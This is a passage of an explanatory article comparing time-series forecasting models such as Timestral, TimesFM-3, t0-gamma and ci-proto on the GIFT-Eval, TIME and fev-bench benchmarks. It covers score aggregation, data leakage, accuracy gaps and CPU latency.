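The choice of divisor matters when a task mixes large and small series. Suppose a shop sells about 1,000 loaves of bread and 10 jars of saffron a day, with average quantile losses of 50 and 5. The WQL is 55/1,010, or 5.4%, and a perfect saffron forecast would lower it only to 5.0%. If $a$ is 100 for bread and 5 for saffron, the scaled losses are 0.5 and 1.0, which average 0.75 per quantile level. A perfect saffron forecast would lower that average to 0.25. A model that is good at small series therefore gains more on fev-bench than on GIFT-Eval.

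### From three tasks to one number

This example compares two invented models on three tasks:

| Task | MASE, seasonal naive | MASE, model A | MASE, model B | Ratio, A | Ratio, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Shop sales | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Hospital admissions | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The benchmarks combine the ratios by their geometric mean, the $R$-th root of the product of $R$ ratios. If $E_r$ is the model's error on task $r$ and $B_r$ the baseline's, then

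$$G = \left(\prod_{r=1}^{R} \frac{E_r}{B_r}\right)^{1/R} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \ln \frac{E_r}{B_r}\right).$$

For model A this is the cube root of $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.36$, or 0.711. For model B it is 0.699. GIFT-Eval and TIME report $G$, so lower is better. fev-bench reports a skill score of $1 - G$, so higher is better, and A scores 28.9% and B 30.1%. An aggregate MASE of 0.70 on GIFT-Eval and a MASE skill score of 30% on fev-bench both mean an error 30% below seasonal naive, though on different tasks.

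With a geometric mean, the baseline doesn't affect the order of the models. Dividing A's aggregate by B's cancels every $B_r$ and leaves 1.017, so A's errors are 1.7% higher than B's with any baseline. GIFT-Eval's maintainers corrected their seasonal naive scores in July 2025, and the update log of the *GIFT-Eval Time Series Forecasting Leaderboard* reports that only a few ranks near the bottom changed.

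If model A failed badly on hospital admissions, with a ratio of 9 instead of 0.9, the ordinary average of its three ratios would jump from 0.73 to 3.43, while the geometric mean would rise from 0.71 to 1.53. Among 100 tasks, the same failure would raise the geometric mean by 2.3% and the ordinary average by about 11%. The geometric mean reduces the effect of one very bad result, but 2.3% is still a lot on GIFT-Eval, where neighbouring models often differ by less than 1%.

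Very easy tasks can also have a large influence. Cutting a ratio from 0.02 to 0.01 improves the aggregate as much as cutting one from 0.8 to 0.4, although the first improvement may be too small to notice in practice. To limit both extremes, fev-bench treats any ratio below 0.01 as 0.01 and any above 100 as 100.

### Win rates

A pairwise win rate is the share of tasks on which one model has a lower error than another, counting ties as half a win. Model A wins two of the three tasks above, a win rate of 67%, but B has the better aggregate because A's two wins are by smaller factors than its one loss.

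Real models can differ in the same way. *TiRex-2* (Podest, Pichler and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to the recurrent model TiRex. The new model beat Chronos-2 on 51% of fev-bench tasks, but its SQL skill score was 1.8 points lower. The 95% confidence interval for the win rate is 41% to 60%, so the two models are about equally likely to do better on a new task of this kind.

The intervals come from a bootstrap, which draws 100 tasks at random from the benchmark's 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the win rate. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Its width shows how much a comparison depends on which tasks the benchmark includes.

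A model's overall win rate is the average of its win rates against each opponent. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari et al., 2025) shows that ranking models by this rate gives the same order as the average rank that GIFT-Eval reports. Both measures change when new models join the leaderboard, whereas a skill score stays the same.

### Three sets of tasks

The dataset counts in this table follow Shchur and colleagues, who count the same data at two sampling intervals as two datasets.

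| | GIFT-Eval | TIME | fev-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | Salesforce | researchers at Nanyang Technological University, Griffith, Tsinghua, Datadog and elsewhere | Amazon |
| First published | October 2024 | February 2026 | September 2025 |
| Tasks | 97 | 98 | 100 |
| Datasets | 55 | 50 | 96 |
| Largest fields | energy 16, nature 9, cloud computing 8 | nature 16, economics 14, retail 6 | energy 26, cloud computing 20, retail 20 |
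| Sampling intervals | 10 seconds to a year | 5 minutes to a quarter | 1 minute to a year |
| Tasks with covariates | none | none | 46 |
| Score for ranges | CRPS | CRPS | SQL |

*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo et al., 2024) provides a common test for foundation models, whose developers had been using different datasets and different train-test splits. The benchmark reserves the last 10% of each dataset for testing. It was published with a separate training corpus of about 230 billion data points that doesn't overlap with the test data.

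Many GIFT-Eval datasets are tested at a short horizon, a medium one 10 times as long and a long one 15 times as long. In 2024, the first versions of TimesFM and Chronos, which fed their own forecasts back in as input, were much less accurate at the longer horizons than a PatchTST trained on each dataset. The longest horizon is 900 steps, and Timestral can forecast 1,024 in one pass. GIFT-Eval therefore never tests the longer forecasts that Timestral makes block by block, where its ranges are most likely to be too narrow.

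Qiao, Pan and colleagues built TIME (*It's TIME*, 2026) because older benchmarks reused the same public datasets, which developers had probably already used for training. They gathered 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used, from government portals, companies, research partners and competitions. People, with help from a language model, chose each forecast horizon to suit how the data is used.

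TIME also cleaned its data. A statistical test flagged series that looked like pure noise for removal, and a filter replaced extreme outliers with the preceding value. This makes sense for comparing models, since no model can forecast noise, but an operator with raw meter readings should expect larger errors than those measured on TIME's data.

Shchur and colleagues built fev-bench mainly to test forecasting with covariates. Earlier collections often included well-known retail datasets but dropped the prices and promotions that came with them. Of the 100 tasks in fev-bench, 30 have known-future covariates, 24 have past-only ones, and 19 have fixed attributes such as a shop's location. Some tasks have more than one kind.

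The covariates make a clear difference. On the 42 tasks where they vary over time, Chronos-2 had a skill score of 47.0% with them and 40.9% without. Forecasting several targets jointly helped much less: on the 35 tasks with more than one target, it raised the score from 54.4% to 55.0%. A high rank on fev-bench therefore says more about a model's use of promotions or weather than a high rank on the other two. (Shchur and colleagues count no covariate tasks in GIFT-Eval, but Petralia and colleagues gave Timestral past-only covariates on the few datasets there that have them.)

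### Which entries compete with each other

Leaderboards mix several kinds of entry. A fine-tuned model has had extra training on the benchmark's own training data. An ensemble combines the forecasts of several models. An agentic entry uses an AI agent to produce forecasts, for example by choosing a method for each series. These can all be useful, but their scores don't measure how well one model forecasts data it has never seen.

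GIFT-Eval has had a separate zero-shot label for that last case since August 2025. To qualify, a model must not have trained on the test data or the training part of any GIFT-Eval dataset. GIFT-Eval labels a foundation model "pretrained" if it used the training part. This is allowed, since the training part exists for this purpose, but it means the model's training data included the earlier history of the series it has to forecast.

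TiRex-2 has an entry under each label:

| TiRex-2 entry | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.6777 | 0.4669 |
| Zero-shot | 0.6973 | 0.4781 |

TiRex-2's zero-shot entry has a 2.9% higher MASE than its other entry. Seven other models in Petralia and colleagues' comparison fall between the two, so a model's rank can change by several places depending on whether its entry is zero-shot. For the zero-shot entry, Podest and colleagues removed all overlapping datasets from the training data. They also report that Chronos-2 trained on GIFT-Eval's training data, which gives it an advantage over zero-shot models on that benchmark. Some of the gap between the TiRex-2 entries may come from the other entry's larger and more varied training set, which can help on any data, rather than from familiarity with the test series.

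Mistral's announcement states that Timestral ranks first on all three benchmarks. In *Mistral AI lance Timestral, une famille de modèles IA de prévision*, the French technology site Developpez.com places it first among pretrained zero-shot models. Petralia and colleagues claim first place only among the models they compare, so an ensemble or an agentic entry could score higher without contradicting their technical report. They emphasise that Timestral used a single set of parameters on all three benchmarks, while TiRex-2 used a separately trained version for each.

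The Forecasting Company drew a similar line in its September comparison, which left out ensembles, agents and fine-tuned systems.

### How test data get into training

Test data leaks most directly when the training corpus contains the values the model has to forecast. This can happen by accident, because the same public datasets appear in different collections under different names. Aksu and colleagues found that the training data of the first TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai models partly overlapped with GIFT-Eval.

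Information about the test can also leak through related series. Suppose the test is to forecast Lyon's electricity demand in spring 2020, and the training data include demand in Paris for the same months. The model has then been trained on the fall in demand during the lockdown, even though the Lyon series was not in its training data. Timestral gets no dates, so it would have to recognise the situation from the shape of the preceding weeks. That is harder but not impossible, because demand in the two cities probably looks similar after rescaling.

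A developer can also fit a benchmark without training on any of it, by building many versions of a model and releasing the one with the best score. Random variation between training runs would improve the score little. Across three runs of TiRex-2, GIFT-Eval MASE had a standard deviation of 0.0006, so the best of 20 such runs would typically be about 0.001 better than the average. Choosing between different data mixtures or designs could improve the score more. Petralia and colleagues don't explain how they chose the released versions.

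GIFT-Eval marks entries with test-data leakage in a column that readers can sort by, but it relies on developers to disclose what they trained on. TIME uses new data to avoid leakage. This protection weakens the longer the data are public, and Timestral came out eight months after TIME.

For each fev-bench task, developers must report whether they trained their model on any part of the dataset at the same sampling interval. If they did, the maintainers replace the model's score on that task with the score of Chronos-Bolt, an older zero-shot model from Amazon. Among the models that Shchur and colleagues tested, this affected 28% of tasks for Moirai 2.0, 10% for TimesFM-2.5 and none for Chronos-2.

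For a strong model, the substitution is a moderate penalty. Suppose a model's error is 0.60 times the baseline's on every task, and Chronos-Bolt's is 0.735 times, close to its actual average for MASE. If ten of the 100 tasks overlap, the model's aggregate becomes

$$0.60^{0.9} \times 0.735^{0.1} = 0.612,$$

and its skill score drops from 40.0% to 38.8%. A model weaker than Chronos-Bolt would gain from the rule. Shchur and colleagues chose substitution over dropping the tasks so that all models remain comparable on the same 100. When they did drop the ten tasks that at least one model had overlapped with, leaving Moirai 2.0 out, the ranking of the others stayed the same.

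### Timestral's own overlap

The technical report does not show whether Timestral meets GIFT-Eval's definition of zero-shot, because the unnamed real datasets used in its post-training could overlap with the benchmark. Petralia and colleagues label the two TiRex-2 entries as pretrained and zero-shot but give no such label for Timestral.

If Timestral's real training data had no overlap with GIFT-Eval, the model would be zero-shot. If the data included the training part of some GIFT-Eval datasets, Timestral would belong with the pretrained entries, where its first place would still be legitimate. If the data overlapped with fev-bench, some of Timestral's scores there would be replaced with those of Chronos-Bolt.

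The distinction matters because the TiRex-2 entries differ in GIFT-Eval MASE by about twice Timestral's lead over TimesFM-3. Overlap may not explain that lead, though, because Timestral also ranks first on TIME, whose datasets are much less likely to be in older training collections. Mistral could settle this by publishing the list of datasets it trained on.

### Criticism and replies

Qiao and colleagues criticize both GIFT-Eval and fev-bench for recycling data. They also object that GIFT-Eval bases its forecast horizons on the sampling interval rather than on what a user of the data would need. Chenghao Liu is a corresponding author of both their paper and GIFT-Eval's, so part of this criticism comes from GIFT-Eval's own team. GIFT-Eval's maintainers responded to earlier complaints about unfair comparisons by adding the leakage column, which several independent groups had requested.

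In a revised version of their paper, Shchur and colleagues reply that 40 of fev-bench's 96 datasets had rarely or never been used to test pretrained models. They point out that developers can now train on TIME's data, so TIME will also come to depend on developers honestly disclosing their training data. They also criticise using one dataset with several forecast horizons, because the results are correlated and add little information. By their count, 42 of GIFT-Eval's 97 tasks repeat a dataset at a different horizon. A model that suits one of these datasets can therefore score better on three tasks.

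The mix of fields is uneven too, with energy, cloud computing and retail supplying 66 of fev-bench's 96 datasets. When Shchur and colleagues gave every field the same total weight, the ranking of the models barely changed. The averaging method had a larger effect on TIME, where the ranking changed when Qiao and colleagues counted each individual series equally instead of each task. They consider it an open question which method is right.

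A poor forecast can also get a good score. Qiao and colleagues show a TimesFM-2.5 forecast that had a MASE of 0.662 but missed every distinctive spike in the series. On erratic data, models often produce a nearly flat line, which keeps the average error low but is useless to someone who needs to know when the spikes will come. Qiao and colleagues therefore recommend looking at plots as well as scores.

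Each benchmark also has ties to a competing model: GIFT-Eval to Moirai, fev-bench to Chronos, and TIME to Toto. The TIME paper discloses that two of its authors work for Datadog, which develops Toto. Mistral did not help build any of the benchmarks, so their tasks are unlikely to have been chosen to favour Timestral.

Hiding the test data or collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist would prevent most leaks. Shchur and colleagues see both as useful additions but poor tools for developing models. Researchers can't see which series a model gets wrong when the data is hidden, and they may have to wait months for a result when the forecasts are about the future.

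## Timestral's scores against TimesFM-3 and other models

Timestral's two closest rivals in October 2026 were both new models: Google's TimesFM-3 and The Forecasting Company's t0-gamma. According to Google Research, TimesFM-3 ranked first among pretrained models on all three benchmarks when it was released on 31 August.

### TimesFM-3 and t0-gamma

TimesFM-3 has 331 million parameters. Google Research's download page, *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, lists 20 transformer layers with tokens of 1,280 numbers, so the network is shallower than Timestral-209M but much wider. TimesFM-3 divides the context into patches of 32 steps, as Timestral does, but forecasts in patches of 64.

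Google also names some of the training data, including GIFT-Eval's training corpus, without the datasets that overlap with fev-bench, and Wikipedia page views up to November 2023. Other researchers can therefore check at least part of the data for overlap with the benchmarks, which they can't do for Timestral.

t0-gamma has 256 million parameters. Its predecessor, t0-beta, came out on 16 September with the same number. *t0*, the technical report on the family, puts t0-beta's CRPS 4.0% above that of TimesFM-3 on GIFT-Eval and 3.5% above it on TIME. By the time Mistral released Timestral on 15 October, t0-gamma had overtaken TimesFM-3 on both benchmarks and on fev-bench. Its GIFT-Eval CRPS was 4.6% lower than t0-beta's. In one month, a single developer had gained more accuracy at a fixed size than now separates any of the three leading models.

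### Scores on the three benchmarks

Petralia and colleagues compare the four Timestral models with more than 30 others. These are the scores of the largest Timestral and four of the best-known competing models. Lower scores are better on GIFT-Eval and TIME, and higher scores are better on fev-bench.

| Model | GIFT-Eval MASE | GIFT-Eval CRPS | TIME MASE | TIME CRPS | fev-bench MASE skill (%) | fev-bench SQL skill (%) |
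|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral-209M | 0.6575 | 0.4460 | 0.6262 | 0.5223 | 39.49 | 50.39 |
| t0-gamma | 0.6608 | 0.4520 | 0.6370 | 0.5340 | 37.99 | 49.42 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.6668 | 0.4557 | 0.6398 | 0.5363 | 37.82 | 48.99 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.6978 | 0.4854 | 0.6620 | 0.5563 | 35.50 | 47.28 |
| Toto 2.0 (largest) | 0.6956 | 0.4759 | 0.6419 | 0.5394 | 32.54 | 44.42 |

Timestral-209M has the best score in every column. The only model that comes between it and t0-gamma is the second-largest Timestral.

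It is easier to compare the gaps as percentages of the rival's error. On GIFT-Eval and TIME, this means dividing one score by the other. On fev-bench, the skill scores first have to become errors. A skill score of 50.39% leaves an error of 49.61% of seasonal naive's, and one of 48.99% leaves 51.01%. The ratio is 0.973, so a gap of 1.4 skill points is a 2.7% lower error. The table shows how far Timestral-209M's error is below each rival's:

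| Rival | GIFT-Eval MASE | GIFT-Eval CRPS | TIME MASE | TIME CRPS | fev-bench MASE | fev-bench SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t0-gamma | 0.5% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 2.2% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.4% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.6% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Chronos-2 | 5.8% | 8.1% | 5.4% | 6.1% | 6.2% | 5.9% |
| Toto 2.0 (largest) | 5.5% | 6.3% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 10.3% | 10.7% |

In its announcement, Mistral compares Timestral with a "previous state of the art" that has 50% more parameters, which fits TimesFM-3. But t0-gamma was the stronger model by then, and it has only about 25% more parameters than Timestral-209M. TimesFM-3 had also lost second place to less familiar models. Falcon-2.0 and Lingjiang2.0 had slightly lower MASE on GIFT-Eval, and QiYao-M was marginally ahead on TIME.

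On GIFT-Eval and TIME, Timestral leads all four other models by more on predicted ranges than on single values. Users who need only a median forecast therefore gain less by choosing Timestral than users who plan with quantiles.

Toto's results vary most between benchmarks. It is close to Timestral on TIME but more than 10% behind on fev-bench, probably because of fev-bench's covariates. In September, The Forecasting Company compared t0-beta with the largest Toto on fev-bench. t0-beta won 29 of the 42 tasks with covariates but only 17 of the 58 without them. For an operator with no weather forecasts or holiday calendar to add, Toto could be much closer to Timestral than it is on fev-bench.

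### What a 2% lower error is worth

If seasonal naive forecasts missed a city's electricity demand by 45 megawatts on average, and each model reduced that error by the same proportion as on GIFT-Eval overall, Chronos-2 would miss by 31.4 megawatts, TimesFM-3 by 30.0, t0-gamma by 29.7 and Timestral-209M by 29.6. Any of these models would cut the average error by about 14 megawatts or more. Switching from TimesFM-3 to Timestral-209M would cut it by another 0.4 megawatts, too little for an operator to notice on a given evening.

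Even a small reduction in error can save a significant amount of money. If the city spends €10 million a year on reserve capacity and the amount it needs is proportional to the forecast error, a 2% lower error saves €200,000 a year. That would pay for switching models, provided the new one is no harder to run.

Accuracy and profit are often less closely linked than this. Macrocosm, a company that models the US power grid, tested t0-beta on hourly electricity prices in Texas. The Forecasting Company reports that t0-beta's average error was $14.46 per megawatt-hour, 39% lower than that of repeating the latest complete day's prices. In a trading simulation, a strategy that used the forecasts made $14.94 million, while one that always sold short, without any forecast, made $11.82 million. The 39% lower error thus added about a quarter to the profit, and even that overstates the benefit, because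 Macrocosm chose each model's strategy with hindsight. A 2% lower error might not increase profit measurably.

An average lead also hides large differences between kinds of series. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) sorts benchmark series into eight structural types and gives each model's error relative to seasonal naive for every type. TimesFM-3's overall MASE on GIFT-Eval is 4.4% lower than Chronos-2's. On the benchmark's short horizons, its advantage ranged from nothing on one type to 7.6% on another. On medium horizons, Chronos-2 had a 14% lower error on one type, although TimesFM-3 was ahead on most of the others. Timestral's lead over TimesFM-3 is about a third as large as TimesFM-3's over Chronos-2, so TimesFM-3 is almost certainly the better choice for some kinds of series.

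*Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (Nicolaysen, 2026) tests Timestral-209M, Timestral-5M and Chronos-2 on forecasting the carbon intensity of electricity (grams of CO₂-equivalent per kilowatt-hour) in nine Norwegian and Swedish market zones. It compares them with two methods fitted to each zone, a seasonal ARIMA model and a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Each foundation model received the last 8,192 hourly values, without covariates, and forecast the next 96 hours. Nicolaysen fixed the design and analysis code before producing any forecasts with these models, which rules out choosing a favourable analysis afterwards.

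On 361 starting days in 2025, all three foundation models had average percentage errors 0.95 to 1.35 percentage points lower than those of both fitted methods. The three models differ by at most 0.4 points. Nicolaysen had estimated from the two fitted methods that a test of this length could reliably detect differences of about 0.41 points. So this user gained more by switching to a foundation model than by picking the best of the three, even though Timestral-209M leads Chronos-2 by more than 5% on all three benchmarks.

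The models might have trained on data from 2025, so Nicolaysen added 14 starting days after Timestral's release. The CRPS, here in grams, was 1.07 for Timestral-209M, 1.11 for Timestral-5M, 1.12 for Chronos-2 and 1.42 for the ARIMA model. The foundation models ranked in the same order as on GIFT-Eval, but two weeks is too short to separate scores this close. Nicolaysen had decided in advance to treat any difference in percentage error below 2.99 points as undetermined on this sample, and all the differences from the fitted methods were smaller.

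### Would the lead hold on other tasks?

Timestral's first place on six scores is closer to three confirmations than six, because the two scores on each benchmark come from the same forecasts. If Timestral and t0-gamma were equally accurate and the benchmarks were independent, Timestral would still beat t0-gamma on all three one time in eight.

The size of the gaps is stronger evidence. To judge it, take the two models' errors on each task and let $d_r$ be the logarithm of their ratio on task $r$. The average of $d_r$ over $R$ tasks gives the gap between the models' aggregate scores. If $d_r$ varies between tasks with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average has a standard error of

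$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{R}}.$$

Petralia and colleagues don't give $\sigma$, but it can be estimated roughly from The Forecasting Company's results. On fev-bench, t0-beta had a 3.9% higher SQL error than TimesFM-3 and beat it on 25 of 100 tasks. It had a 1.1% higher error than Chronos-2 and beat it on 43. If $d_r$ is normally distributed with mean $\mu$, the model with the higher error wins a share $\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$ of the tasks, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both results then imply that $\sigma$ is about 6%.

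With that value of $\sigma$ and about 100 tasks, the 95% margin of error is ±1.2%. Timestral leads TimesFM-3 by more than this on all six scores, and t0-gamma on all but GIFT-Eval MASE, where its lead is 0.5%. If $\sigma$ were 10%, the margin would be ±2.0%, and Timestral's lead would exceed it on five scores against TimesFM-3 but only two against t0-gamma. The margin on GIFT-Eval should be somewhat wider than these figures because many of its tasks reuse a dataset at another horizon.

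Timestral leads t0-gamma by 0.003 MASE on GIFT-Eval, the figure in the title of slabb's test. That gap is about five times the standard deviation between training runs of TiRex-2, so luck in training is unlikely to explain it. Timestral would probably still be slightly ahead if Mistral retrained it and tested it on the same 97 tasks, but t0-gamma could just as easily come first on 97 different tasks of the same kind.

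The bell curve is a convenient assumption, and some pairs of models clearly don't fit it:

| Comparison on fev-bench | SQL error of the first model | Tasks won by the first model |
|---|---|---|
| t0-beta and TimesFM-3 | 3.9% higher | 25 of 100 |
| t0-beta and Chronos-2 | 1.1% higher | 43 of 100 |
| TiRex-2 and Chronos-2 | 3.4% higher | 51 of 100 |
| t0-beta and Toto 2.0 (largest) | 4.1% lower | 46 of 100 |

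In the last two rows, the model with the better average lost more tasks than it won. Its average was better because of large differences on a minority of tasks, so it matters little to a user whose data resemble the other tasks.

Petralia and colleagues report that Timestral-209M beats each rival they selected on a majority of tasks, by both scores of each benchmark. Its lead is therefore much less likely to come from just a handful of tasks.

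A majority can be narrow, however, and Petralia and colleagues report no confidence intervals. With 100 tasks, the margin of error on a win rate is about ten percentage points, so two equally good models could produce a rate of 55%. A win rate on a single benchmark would have to reach about 60% to rule that out. Pooling the 295 tasks of all three benchmarks reduces the margin to about six points, so 56% would be enough.

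### Scores from the developer

Mistral ran the tests itself and submitted the results to the GIFT-Eval and TIME leaderboards, which is normal practice. Anyone can download the weights and repeat the tests, so a false score would be easy to expose. The bigger uncertainty is whether the undisclosed training data overlap with the benchmarks, which repeating the tests wouldn't settle.

Scores for the same model can also differ slightly between sources. In September, The Forecasting Company reported an SQL skill score of 48.7% for TimesFM-3 on fev-bench, while Petralia and colleagues report 48.99%. Neither source explains the difference, which is about a fifth of Timestral's lead over TimesFM-3 on that score. Using the lower figure would make the lead larger.

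Readers who want an independent comparison with t0-gamma can run one with *tfc-t0*, The Forecasting Company's software package, which runs the model locally with PyTorch or on Apple's own chips. The most useful comparison would be a backtest on their own series, with the same context and covariates for both models. A few weeks of forecasts won't be enough to detect a difference in error as small as 2%. Users who find no clear difference can choose by speed or licence.

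### A new leader on fev-bench

Timestral lost first place on fev-bench in November 2026. *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026) introduces ci-proto, a family of five forecasting models from the company Continuous Intelligence. The largest, ci-proto XL, has the highest skill scores on fev-bench for MASE and SQL, ahead of all four Timestral models, t0-gamma and TimesFM-3. Continuous Intelligence ran ci-proto itself and took the other models' scores from the official leaderboard.

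ci-proto uses attention across series, as Timestral does, but replaces attention over time with a linear recurrence called Mamba-3. A recurrence processes the patches in order and carries forward a state $h_t$, a fixed-size summary of everything so far. In simplified form,

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the token for patch $t$, and $A_t$ and $B_t$ determine how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new patch to add. Each patch takes the same amount of work, so the cost grows in proportion to the length of the context, while the cost of attention grows with its square. Because the formula is linear in $h_{t-1}$, two steps combine into one:

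$$h_t = A_t A_{t-1} h_{t-2} + A_t B_{t-1} x_{t-1} + B_t x_t.$$

A processor can therefore work on many patches in parallel instead of computing each state in turn. The original TiRex can't do this because its recurrence is nonlinear.

The five ci-proto models also make up the whole Pareto front on fev-bench, so no rival in the comparison matches them on both accuracy and size. Mistral claimed that no public model of the same size forecasts better than Timestral. That claim was about the models available in October, and it is now out of date on fev-bench.

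The comparison slightly favours ci-proto because its developers used fev-bench's validation data, which are separate from the test data, to set two constants in the processing around the network. This is legitimate, but it adapts the forecasts to the benchmark, and Petralia and colleagues mention no such adjustment for Timestral. *Time Flies When You Parallelise* gives no scores for GIFT-Eval or TIME. Among the single models discussed here, ci-proto XL leads on fev-bench, and Timestral-209M still has the best scores on GIFT-Eval and TIME.

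The same researchers tested Timestral-209M and five other rivals on forecasting a household's electricity use, minute by minute, through a scheduled power cut. The histories were very long and contained only one earlier power cut, so a model had to use that event to forecast the new one. After extra training on long series, ci-proto XL forecast the power cut almost exactly, even when the earlier one was 2 million minutes (3.8 years) back.

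As released, Timestral-209M uses at most the last 32,768 steps, the longest limit of the six rivals but less than 23 days of minute-by-minute data. When the researchers removed the limits, Timestral and three other transformers ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte graphics processor before reaching 2 million steps. Chronos-2 reached that length but took 42 seconds per forecast, compared with 8 seconds for ci-proto.

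This test was hard for the other models because they lacked the extra training, which had included rare scheduled events of this kind. The recurrent TiRex-2 could process the full history in 6 seconds, but it used the earlier power cut only if the cut was within a few thousand steps. Recurrence makes long histories practical to process, but isn't enough on its own to make a model use them. A simpler remedy for Timestral is to average the readings over 15 minutes, which extends its limit to 341 days but loses finer detail.

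## Four model sizes and running without a GPU

The four Timestral models share one design and one training recipe. In the table, width is the length of a token. Latency is the time a model takes to forecast 96 steps from 2,048 steps of context, as in the substation example. Petralia and colleagues measured it on a server processor, first with eight threads (parallel streams of computation) and then with one.

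| Model | Width | Blocks | File size | GIFT-Eval MASE | Latency, 8 threads | Latency, 1 thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral-5M | 192 | 8 | 21 MB | 0.7049 | 17 ms | 16 ms |
| Timestral-28M | 384 | 12 | 111 MB | 0.6780 | 31 ms | 56 ms |
| Timestral-123M | 640 | 20 | 490 MB | 0.6589 | 85 ms | 210 ms |
| Timestral-209M | 768 | 24 | 837 MB | 0.6575 | 113 ms | 345 ms |

The files store each parameter as a 32-bit number, which takes four bytes:

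$$209.3 \text{ million} \times 4 \text{ bytes} = 837 \text{ MB}.$$

Most of the parameters are in the attention and feed-forward layers, whose matrices have heights and widths proportional to $d$, the length of each token's vector. With $B$ blocks, these layers have about $14.25\,d^2B$ parameters, which is 202 million of the largest model's 209 million. From the smallest model to the largest, $d$ quadruples and $B$ triples, so the number of parameters in these layers grows 48-fold.

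Accuracy improves much more slowly. Going from 5M to 28M parameters lowers the GIFT-Eval error by 3.8%, from 28M to 123M by 2.8%, and from 123M to 209M by only 0.2%. The last step is the smallest relative increase in size, but the gain per doubling also falls, from 1.6% to 1.3% to 0.3%. Because the last step improves all six benchmark scores by only 0.2% to 0.6%, a much larger Timestral might not be much more accurate without other changes. Petralia and colleagues, however, take this gain as a reason to train larger models.

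### Why a processor is enough

Each token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The substation forecast has 67 tokens, so one pass through the largest model takes about

$$2 \times 209.3 \text{ million} \times 67 \approx 28 \text{ billion operations}.$$

A single core of a modern server processor can do this in a fraction of a second. If each of the 2,144 time steps had its own token, the calculation would take 32 times as long, or about 11 seconds on one core, not counting the extra comparisons in attention. Forecasting all three patches in one pass also avoids repeating the calculation for each patch.

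Moving the parameters from memory to the processor also takes time. A language model that generates one token at a time has to read all its parameters for each token. With 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, generating 96 tokens means reading 14 gigabytes 96 times. At the same precision, Timestral-209M reads at most 0.4 gigabytes per pass, and one pass covers the whole day.

### How Mistral timed the models

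Petralia and colleagues used a 48-core AMD EPYC 9454 and timed the released software from the input series to the finished forecast. They stored the parameters in bfloat16, a two-byte format that changed the forecasts by less than 0.2%. They used PyTorch's compiler, which turns the model into faster code for that machine. The latencies are medians of 50 runs after a warm-up, so they exclude the time to load and compile the model, which would make a program that restarts for every forecast considerably slower.

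Each forecast took two passes, because the software also forecasts the negated series, turns the result the right way up and averages the two. Negation swaps high and low quantiles. If $q_\tau(x)$ is the forecast at level $\tau$ for series $x$, the final quantile is

$$\hat q_\tau = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[q_\tau(x) - q_{1-\tau}(-x)\big].$$

If the model puts the 0.9 quantile of demand at 120 megawatts and the 0.1 quantile of the negated series at −116, the software flips the sign of the second number and returns the average, 118. Averaging two slightly different forecasts tends to cancel some of their errors, but Petralia and colleagues don't report how much accuracy the second pass adds. Skipping it would save up to half the time.

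With eight threads, the forecasts took 17 to 113 ms. The largest model has 40 times as many parameters as the smallest but took less than seven times as long, because preparing data and starting each calculation take the same time regardless of the model's size. Extra threads don't reduce that time. They made the largest model 3.1 times as fast but didn't speed up the smallest.

Even for the largest model, using eight threads per forecast is inefficient when making many forecasts. Each forecast takes 113 ms on eight cores, or 0.9 seconds of processor time, compared with 0.345 seconds on a single core. Eight threads are useful when somebody is waiting for one forecast, but with thousands of series it is better to run one series per core.

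### The announcement's different figures

Mistral's announcement gives 10 ms for the smallest model and 140 ms for the largest, also on eight threads and for the same kind of forecast. The smallest model is faster in the announcement than in the technical report and the largest is slower, so a different processor alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The 28M model is five times as fast as the 209M in the announcement, but 3.6 times as fast in the technical report.

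Two differences in the earlier test's setup could together explain this pattern. If that test used one pass per forecast, the fixed overhead would have been lower, which helps the smallest model most. If it also used four-byte parameters, they would have slowed the largest model more than the single pass sped it up. This is only a guess, because the announcement doesn't include the setup.

Some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs. In a separate test with the same settings, Petralia and colleagues found that a context of 32,768 steps took about 9 to 12 times as long as one of 2,048. The smallest model took 119 ms at the longer length, which implies about 13 ms at the shorter one, not 17 ms. The technical report's figures are still the better guide because their setup is known.

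### Forecasting 100,000 series every 15 minutes

A large utility might have 100,000 meters and want a new forecast for each of them every 15 minutes, or 900 seconds. Petralia and colleagues measured how many series one core can forecast per second when it processes them in batches of 16. For the largest model the rate is 3.5, so the utility needs

$$\frac{100{,}000}{900 \times 3.5} = 31.7,$$

or 32 cores. The other models need fewer:

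| Model | Series per second per core | Cores needed | GIFT-Eval MASE above the largest model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral-5M | 106 | 2 | 7.2% |
| Timestral-28M | 24 | 5 | 3.1% |
| Timestral-123M | 5.9 | 19 | 0.2% |
| Timestral-209M | 3.5 | 32 | |

All four models would fit on the 48-core processor that Mistral used, but 32 cores leave only 1% to spare for the largest. The estimate also assumes that busy cores don't slow each other down, which they may well do because they share access to memory. The utility also has to fetch the readings and store the results.

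The calculation spreads the work over the full 15 minutes, so the last forecasts are ready just as the next readings arrive. That is fast enough for planning tomorrow's supply but too slow for reacting to a sudden fault. To finish within one minute, the utility would need 477 cores with the largest model, or 16 with the smallest.

A GPU makes sense for such short deadlines. One Nvidia H100 forecasts 3,650 series per second with the largest model, about as many as 1,000 CPU cores. It finishes all 100,000 series in 27 seconds, or in five seconds with the smallest model.

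### Longer contexts and more series

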